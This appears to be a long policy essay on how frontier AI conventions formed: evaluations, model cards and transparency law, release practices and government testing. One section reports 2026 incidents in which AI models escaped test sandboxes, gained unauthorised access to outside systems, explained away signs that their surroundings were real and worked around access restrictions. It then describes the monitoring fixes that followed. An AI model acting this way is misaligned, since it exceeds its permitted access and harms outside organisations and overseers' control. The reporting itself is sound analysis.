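In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an intermediary. Each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's already released models, with some external safeguards switched off, and both published their findings that August. The tests mostly covered behaviour, such as willingness to help with misuse, flattery of users and invented facts, so they were closer to alignment evaluation than to testing for dangerous capabilities.

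Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than its own models did, while o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer questions but gave more wrong answers.

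The exercise showed that a developer's private tests can work on a rival's models and reveal differences that would be hard to see from inside one company. The two companies did not adopt a common set of tests or intend the results as a strict ranking, and the exercise depended on both agreeing to it.

### What the accidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026 the tests themselves became a source of harm. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The incident led to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to carry out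 similar reviews.

In Anthropic's case, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. In August the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a separate test, for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. So neither the developers nor a government evaluator had a procedure that reliably kept tests from affecting outsiders.

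Anthropic paused its outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, described the practices it now asked of every organisation testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should check this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task may look for a way round it. They should give the model its limits as instructions, because a statement such as "you have no internet access" may be false. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes beyond its limits.

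Each of these rules addresses a problem that had occurred or could easily have occurred. They fit Hayek's account of articulation fairly well. Testers and their partners had presumably assumed that a test environment would be sealed, until it turned out that nobody had checked.

In July Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September it thought that the models' reasoning had been biased, since they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff discovered only after they began assembling records to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

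Outside investigators can be valuable even when they have no power to compel anyone. Anthropic's agreement gave METR access to records from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. OpenAI had already brought in METR, which published a report on the Hugging Face incident in August. Fortune (2026) noted that the two companies also gave similar accounts of what had gone wrong.

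The accidents changed what developers test for and how they test for it. Anthropic admitted that it had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It built a simulation of this kind, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is encouraging, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic was cautious about how far the results would carry over to the real world.

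It also built a test that drew on the OpenAI accident, which was possible because OpenAI had made the details public. This is perhaps the clearest case of adjustment between the two companies.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones, with minimal effects, but some involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

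OpenAI changed its practice too. On 23 October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes training and evaluating models in offline environments, and using the company's strongest models to search those environments for weaknesses. By November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

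OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, which announced its change two weeks earlier, but similar circumstances are at least as likely an explanation. OpenAI had suffered a serious incident of its own in July and had every reason to make the change anyway. Anthropic says that OpenAI influenced it, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's July review and made clear that Anthropic should strengthen the test environments themselves. Similar changes at two companies are also far from an industry norm.

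### The four questions applied to evaluation

Evaluation practice as a whole has no single author, although most of its parts do. Companies wrote the thresholds, the British institute wrote Inspect, and contractors built many of the exercises. No one has final authority over how these fit together. But the people who made these parts know one another's work very well, and some have moved between the companies and the institutes, so the practice is much less anonymous than a language or a custom of merchants.

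People were testing models before release before anyone wrote the practice down as a rule. OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center were doing it before the 2023 proposal, and well before the EU made it a duty. Formal thresholds mostly developed in the opposite order, because companies wrote them first and then had to work out how to apply them. The rules about internet access fall in between. Many testers already meant to seal their environments, but the written rules added checks that had been missing. OpenAI is still at this stage with its training safeguards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers early guidelines that the company expects to revise, and says the company is working on a framework to codify them.

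The expectation that a developer will test a frontier model before release is a general rule, since it applies to any developer and leaves the method open. METR's eight-week investigation was an assigned task. Anthropic's rules for its testing partners are harder to classify. They apply equally to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, but they exist to protect one company's evaluations, and partners must accept them to get access. They are probably best seen as rules of organisation that also bind people outside the company. If other developers began to ask the same of their partners, the rules would become more general, even if their wording stayed the same.

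Shevlane and colleagues foresaw the outline of the current practice. Developers now test for dangerous capabilities and use the results when deciding on release and safeguards, much as the group recommended, which counts against calling the practice wholly spontaneous. The details were far less predictable. Which exercises a developer ran at the end of 2026, and whether a model could reach the internet during them, depended partly on accidents at two companies and on what each chose to tell the other.

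## How did model documentation go from research proposal to legal duty?

Developers report their dangerous-capability tests in system cards, which descend from a much shorter document with a different purpose. In 2018, researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should publish a page or two about it. AI companies adopted the idea and changed most of its contents. By the start of 2026, California and the European Union both legally required this general kind of documentation.

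### Two proposals from 2018

The earlier of two related proposals, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet. The idea came from the electronics industry, where even the simplest component has a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper's questions fell into seven groups, covering a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance.

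The group worded its questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want anyone to treat them as a checklist. It also opposed automating the process because it hoped people would think about the questions while building a dataset and perhaps change what they were doing.

Timnit Gebru was also one of the nine authors of the companion proposal for models. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, suggested nine sections:

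1. model details, such as the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and a contact for questions
2. intended uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope
3. factors that might affect performance, such as a person's age or skin type, or the camera
4. metrics
5. evaluation data
6. training data
7. quantitative analyses
8. ethical considerations
9. caveats and recommendations

The most important sections of the proposed model card were those on factors and quantitative analyses. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and nobody had noticed until the systems were in use. A model card would therefore report results separately for each group and for combinations such as older women. The two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

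Mitchell and colleagues gave developers wide discretion over what to disclose. They described the sections as "not intended to be complete or exhaustive", accepted that details of training data might be impossible to provide, and did not ask companies to reveal proprietary methods.

### From two pages to 28,000 words

The format spread partly because people made it easy to use. In 2020 Google released a free toolkit for producing cards, according to its *Model Cards*. Hugging Face added a writing tool and a guidebook, and Margaret Mitchell joined the company in 2021. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, listed these tools alongside lessons for schoolchildren. It also found that cards moderately affected how often people downloaded a model, which gave developers a reason to write one even when no one required it.

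OpenAI published a model card for its GPT-2 language model in 2019 and named the 2018 paper as its inspiration. It published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. According to *AI System Disclosures*, by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, a model card covers one model, while a system card covers a whole AI system, often built from several models. Developers now use the two names fairly loosely.

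By September 2026, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns these documents into trading cards, had a set of 28 covering nine developers, including Mistral in France and Moonshot and DeepSeek in China. It listed the GPT-6 Astra document as 28,000 words long.

The cards' content changed as much as their length. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, the GPT-4 card relied on vivid examples of risks and accounts of how OpenAI had reduced them, while the cards for Claude 4 and Meta's Muse Spark give much more space to thresholds, scorecards and outside evaluations. Google DeepMind split the equivalent material for Gemini 3 Pro among a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods.

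Model cards still include some of the 2018 fields. They name the developer and the version, describe intended uses and limitations, and report test results. But results for separate demographic groups are now at most a small part of a frontier model's card. Basic facts about the model have also become scarce. Six companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, disclosed none of the basic model information, such as size and architecture, that Wan, Klyman and colleagues looked for in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

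Developers also disclose little about the people and data behind their models. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing and found an average score of 1.77 out of 5. In 55% of cases the card contained no evidence, and most of the neglected aspects were social or concerned labour.

Named researchers therefore designed the template, but not the form it later took. Mitchell and colleagues plainly hoped others would adopt it, and Google's toolkit was built to encourage this. Still, they could not make OpenAI publish anything, and a reader in 2018 would not have expected their paper to lead to long reports on whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. Bruce Caldwell's distinction between proposing a rule and selecting one fits the case well, because a few researchers proposed the card and many separate organisations decided which parts to keep.

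That selection did not necessarily favour what the public most needed, because companies generally dropped the parts of the card that could harm their business. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas details of training data can attract copyright lawsuits and details of computing power can help competitors.

### What the law took over

When California's legislature passed SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, it knew that it was building on existing practice. It found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces this finding.

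Since January 2026, California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under their safety frameworks.

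A developer that includes all this in a system card or model card meets its duty without writing a separate report. The next paragraph of the section, in CounselStack's copy, encourages but does not require developers to go further.

Most of the basic contents that California's statute requires could have come from the first two sections of the 2018 template. The summaries it requires from large developers match what OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing. California adopted the practice in the form frontier developers had given it. The statute does not mention results for different groups of people, which the template's designers had cared about most.

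The European Union also began with existing documents but produced a form. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a way to comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, using comments from more than 1,000 other people and organisations, as The Decoder reported. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the form so that companies could record everything in one place. Signing the Code is optional, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

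The *Model Documentation Form* marks who may see each item. Companies that build products on the model receive their items without asking, while the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only on request and for a stated legal purpose. The public has no right to see the form, although Wan and colleagues note that the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of it. The Act separately requires a public summary of training data.

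| Information | 2018 model card | Recent frontier system cards | California's report | EU form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the model, and when | Yes, with a contact | Yes | Yes, with a contact | Yes, with evidence that the model is authentic |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results for each demographic group | Central | Little | No | No |
| Model type and architecture | Yes | Often withheld | No | Yes |
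| Training data | Where possible | Little | No | Yes |
| Energy use | No | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | No | Central | Summaries, from large developers | No; a separate chapter of the Code deals with safety |
| Part played by outside evaluators | No | Sometimes | Yes, from large developers | No |

The law added fairly little to the list of topics. California mainly added a deadline and a minimum that every frontier developer has to meet, and a duty on large developers to state how far outsiders took part. The EU added evidence of authenticity and a duty to record energy use, and gave officials a right to ask for the answers. It also brought back the details of architecture and training data that the 2018 authors had asked for and many companies had stopped publishing, though mostly not for the general public.

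### How well does the norm hold?

The best measure over time is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose third edition Wan and colleagues produced in December 2025. They scored thirteen companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 specific pieces of information, called indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two people scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and every company had a chance to respond.

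The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so most of the earlier improvement seems to have disappeared within a year. The rise and fall are partly due to changes in measurement. In 2024, companies could for the first time earn points by reporting new information to the researchers, which raised scores. In 2025, the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter, and added several secretive companies.

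However, the nine companies scored in both years provide firmer evidence of decline. Seven did worse, and some withdrew facts they had previously given in answer to the same questions. AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the size of its training data, and OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power.

OpenAI and Anthropic received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators. Both belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. All five Forum members in the index finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, the similarity arose because each company watched the others, which is at least the kind of process Hayek had in mind.

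Companies have sometimes broken the expectation that they will publish a card when they release a model. In February 2025 OpenAI launched its deep research tool about three weeks before publishing the system card. That March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, to the public, and it published a short model card in April. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examines the fuller report, which came out on 27 June. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in late August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but never a technical report.

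Google and OpenAI answered critics by arguing that the expectation of a model card did not cover the model in question, not that cards were unnecessary. This suggests that they accepted the expectation in general. Two questions remained open: whether an experimental launch counts as a release, and who decides which models are at the frontier. Hayek thought that disputes like these lead people to put a rule into words. California's statute answers the second question with a computing threshold and partly answers the first by tying the deadline to deployment.

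The index cannot show whether the new duties have improved matters, because its researchers finished scoring before California's law took effect and before the EU could impose penalties. The index also covers much more than either law.

### Reporting the same test in different ways

A card can arrive on time and still be hard to compare with anyone else's. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting one kind of test, the question sets that measure a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups. A report should explain:

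- what threat the test relates to
- how the testers built and marked it
- how they drew out the model's best performance
- how the model did
- how people, or some other point of comparison, did
- what the developer concluded

The standard covers how well a report describes a test, not how good the test was. If a detail might help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

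Researchers applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that all three companies had used versions of the same virology test. Only Google gave the margin of error, and only the other two gave scores for human experts. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another. None of the reports met any of the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's mind.

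Differences in method can hide a real change in a model. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's report therefore showed no progress in a skill where progress is worrying. However, SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the report came out.

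STREAM has rivals. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers its own template, based on a survey of 25 earlier works on AI evaluation, and puts more emphasis than STREAM does on who did the testing and what access they had. Developers can adopt either, both or neither.

Some of the people who write these templates also help write the law. Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, helps lead the transparency index and co-wrote STREAM. Bommasani was also vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU Code's transparency chapter, and a lead writer of the expert report that California's bill set out to implement, according to a California Assembly analysis. This is closer to Hayek's account of the Roman jurists, a small profession that put existing practice into words, than to the growth of a custom among strangers. It also means that one group's view of what matters can enter several supposedly separate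 documents.

### What would a compulsory template gain and lose?

The argument for requiring everyone to fill in the same form is that readers could then compare the answers, and the transparency index provides some evidence for it. In 2025 its researchers gave companies a template with a sample answer for each indicator. Their answers were more uniform than in earlier years and more often contained the specific fact requested. IBM followed the sample format almost throughout.

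A form does not guarantee informative answers, though. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same statement that the information was proprietary. The researchers had also learned from earlier editions that vague questions get vague replies. They once gave credit for any clear description of a model's capabilities, but stopped because answers such as "text generation" were not useful. Some of California's fields, such as intended uses, are about as broad as that question.

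The main drawback of a compulsory template is that it reflects what people were worried about when they wrote it. If a legislature had made the nine sections proposed in 2018 compulsory in 2019, developers would have had to report error rates by skin type, which would have been valuable, but nothing in the form would have prompted them to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. They might have added such tests anyway, but staff who have to complete a legal form have less time for anything it doesn't cover. The index also aged quickly, since its researchers replaced more than half of their questions after two editions. Google concludes that no single format will suit every model, which is reasonable, although Google has an interest in saying so because it would have to fill in the format.

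Another worry is that developers will do only what the law requires. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that they might treat its proposed standard as a maximum instead of a minimum. Leading companies have shown little sign of this so far. OpenAI published its 28,000-word card for GPT-6 Astra eight months after California's law took effect, and a small fraction of that length would have covered the required fields. The risk is probably greater for companies that never wanted to publish much, but for them even the minimum may be an improvement.

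California's law accepts a system card in any format, which leaves developers free to report new kinds of test but gives readers little help in comparing results. The EU form makes answers easier to compare, but mainly for officials and for companies that build on the models.

The 2018 template and California's transparency report are both tied to a model's release, so neither was designed for models that a company uses only internally. The paper on internal deployments proposes a list of what developers should disclose about such models, including those they use for AI research. From the start, the list was meant to inform reporting rules under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code.

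## Who sets the conventions for releasing a frontier model?

A developer is expected to publish a model card when it releases a model, but "release" can mean several things. The developer may put the model online for anyone to copy, sell access to a copy that stays on its own computers, or lend it to a few chosen organisations. These options differ mainly in how fully the developer can withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

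A developer's control over a released model depends on who holds the weights, the billions of numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. If only the developer has them, it can monitor how people use the model, refuse some requests, close accounts and switch the model off. It gives up these controls if it publishes the weights. It can still attach a licence, but will rarely know who breaks it, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

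| Way of releasing | What the developer still controls | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Whether and when to take the next step | Any weights it published at an earlier stage |
| Access through the company's servers | Who has an account, which requests to refuse, which version runs | Answers that users already have, including those that rivals use to train their own models |
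| Limited access for vetted users | The same, and the list of users | Whatever those users made or learned |
| Downloadable weights | The terms of the licence | The model itself |

Staged release is a matter of timing, so developers can combine it with any of the others.

### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. AI researchers commonly published the weights of their models then, as Google had done with BERT a few months before. OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and held back the larger ones and the training data. It feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released a version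 with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), it hoped to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. During those months, OpenAI gave the larger versions to a few research partners. Survey participants found the full model's writing only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, and a detector OpenAI built could identify about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI also found minimal evidence of misuse, which made it more confident about publishing the rest. But the limited misuse is weak evidence about whether the delay was necessary, because the public did not have the versions that worried OpenAI for most of the period.

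The delay could work only if nobody else published an equivalent. In August 2019 two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Staged release was therefore a candidate for a convention in the strict sense, a rule that each actor wants to follow as long as the others do.

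Few developers followed OpenAI's example when it held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019. The largest version of Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news, was at first available only to researchers who applied. But Salesforce published a slightly larger model than GPT-2 in full that September, and Google published one about seven times the size of GPT-2 in October.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that some researchers still recommended staged release, but that the stages had no standard length. It also describes how Stability AI tried staged release in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company first offered the model through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

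### Why the strongest models stayed on company servers

OpenAI took a different approach to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. In June 2020 it began renting out access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the model's answer. Customers had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed their products before launch.

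OpenAI openly gave both commercial and safety reasons for keeping the model on its own servers. The fees would pay for research, and few customers could have run such a large model themselves. The company could also cut off harmful uses it discovered, which it could not have done after publishing the weights. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, and a year later ChatGPT brought the same arrangement to the general public. Anthropic and Google also kept their strongest models on servers.

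Nobody had to negotiate the practice of charging for each use of a model and keeping its weights from rivals, because a company that has spent heavily on training has an obvious interest in doing both. Hayek noted that people follow some rules simply because they face similar circumstances, and this practice seems to be an example. It may not even be a convention in the strict sense, because a company would probably keep valuable weights to itself whatever its competitors did.

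Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to provide access to models through their own servers, so the practice is weak evidence of how much they value safety. Cases where the two motives conflict are better evidence, such as when a company offers a model to only a few customers although it could sell it widely.

### The developers who publish their weights

Other developers kept publishing weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but somebody posted the weights online about a week later. That July, Meta let anyone download the next version, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission.

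Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, now make the best downloadable models. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use, including training other models.

These developers have release norms of their own. A developer typically posts the weights on Hugging Face with a licence, a model card and a technical report. It often publishes several sizes, so that people with modest hardware can run one, and helps the makers of popular software support the model from the first day. A developer that ignores these habits will probably have fewer users. The habits are true conventions, in that they are worth following largely because everyone else's tools are built around them, but they mostly concern usefulness.

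Releasing a downloadable model also poses a different safety problem, because the developer can't recall it and has to consider beforehand what users might turn it into. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2, it retrained the larger one to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach its High threshold.

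Governments have begun to treat the two groups separately. Three anonymous sources told POLITICO that the White House planned to exempt open-weight models from its vetting of advanced models for cyber risks (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Officials also largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

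Open-weight and closed models have different release norms, but it is less clear that they belong to two separate orders, because a single company often releases both. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps Gemini on its servers. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 family in 2025 but not the largest model, Qwen3-Max.

The two groups also constrain each other. A developer gains little by withholding an ability that anyone can download, as the GPT-2 copy showed. A company that restricts or overprices its model gives customers a reason to try a downloadable one. This looks to me like one order with two sets of rules, by Hayek's definition of order, because what people can expect from either group depends on the other.

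The exemption for open models matters more as they catch up with closed ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that open models did not yet offer the same advanced capabilities as the top American models. If an open model matches one whose cyber abilities a company has restricted, the restriction will protect very little.

### Choosing the users

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities, to a small group of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI set up a similar programme, Daybreak.

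The companies soon lost sole control over who could use their models. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and organisations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the White House gave approval for private companies' releases.

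In September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had already recommended that a neutral third party, perhaps a "staged release board", decide who receives early access. Auditors could then report unflattering findings without fear of losing access. Neither a developer nor a government that wants early access for itself is neutral in that sense.

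### How voluntary is government testing?

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the testing agreements between developers and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as voluntary and traces the process to the Biden administration. New agreements in May 2026 allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

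On 2 June President Trump added a second arrangement, which concerns cyber capabilities and has a larger role for the intelligence agencies. The official text is the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It works in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models qualify.
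2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the limited release, and the order sets no waiting period before the public release. It also rules out using this section to require a licence or permit. A developer can therefore legally decline to take part, and only new legislation, such as the bills that would let officials block a release, could change that.

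In practice, it is less clear who sets the conventions. Shortly before the White House finished its framework, Hess (2026) listed whether it was truly voluntary as one of the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The White House completed the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

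A British case shows the limits of an informal request. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not be able to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) carried an October report from the Telegraph that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and had now reversed that decision. No statute had changed in either country. If the report is right, one government stopped an established practice by asking developers to end it, and the practice could resume once that government withdrew its request.

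Secrecy also makes the threshold hard to plan around. People know what a general rule requires before they act, but a developer without access to the classified threshold has to ask whether its model is covered. Mingyan Liu objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

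Liu also pointed out that there were no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a status that The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres assess the tests and that the national standards agency publish criteria for partners. Publishing the criteria seems the easier reform, since it would not require anyone to reveal the cyber tests. It would also replace something close to a list of favoured companies with a rule that any company could try to meet.

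The administration has also sought promises directly from the companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed to deadlines for four of its main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). They are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is still nonbinding, but a company will find it harder to quietly ignore a deadline it accepted in front of its rivals.

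### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Developers also have to decide whether to release what a model has discovered. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies did not regard them as an immediate threat to the public.

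Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

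Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The companies may therefore be following an unstated rule of publishing a weakness if nobody depends on the broken system and withholding it if many people do. Two cases are too few to establish that, and the government's closer involvement in December could also explain the difference.

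Two rivals reached the same position and signed one text, which is not the kind of adjustment at a distance that produces a cosmos. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration had also coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

### What software security did first

People who find flaws in software have faced a similar choice for decades. If they publish at once, attackers learn of the flaw before the maker can fix it, but if they tell only the maker, the maker may do nothing. In the 1990s many researchers lost patience and posted flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, and makers resented the practice.

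The quarrel led people to write rules down. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave makers five working days to reply. That year the CERT Coordination Center, a security organisation at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that it would generally publish flaws 45 days after the first report. Google's Project Zero team later chose 90 days. Telling the maker first and publishing after a delay became known as coordinated disclosure.

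Formal standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities came later. In 2002 two security researchers, Steven Christey and Chris Wysopal, proposed one to the body that sets technical standards for the internet, but withdrew it when members objected that the subject was outside their remit. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard in 2014, and in 2022 the European Union required each member state to appoint a coordinator for disclosures. Hayek described a similar sequence in law, in which people follow rules in practice before anyone writes them down.

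OpenAI borrowed from the software security practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure in 2019, when it called the partial release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for the practice. Trump's June order also drew on it by setting up a clearinghouse through which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs.

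In software, the person who finds a flaw usually works for someone other than the maker, and the threat of publication gives the maker a reason to fix it quickly. By contrast, one company builds a restricted model, judges how dangerous it is and decides when to widen access, perhaps with advice from officials. The AI norms have no equivalent of the 90-day deadline, after which an outsider can publish even if the maker hasn't fixed the flaw.

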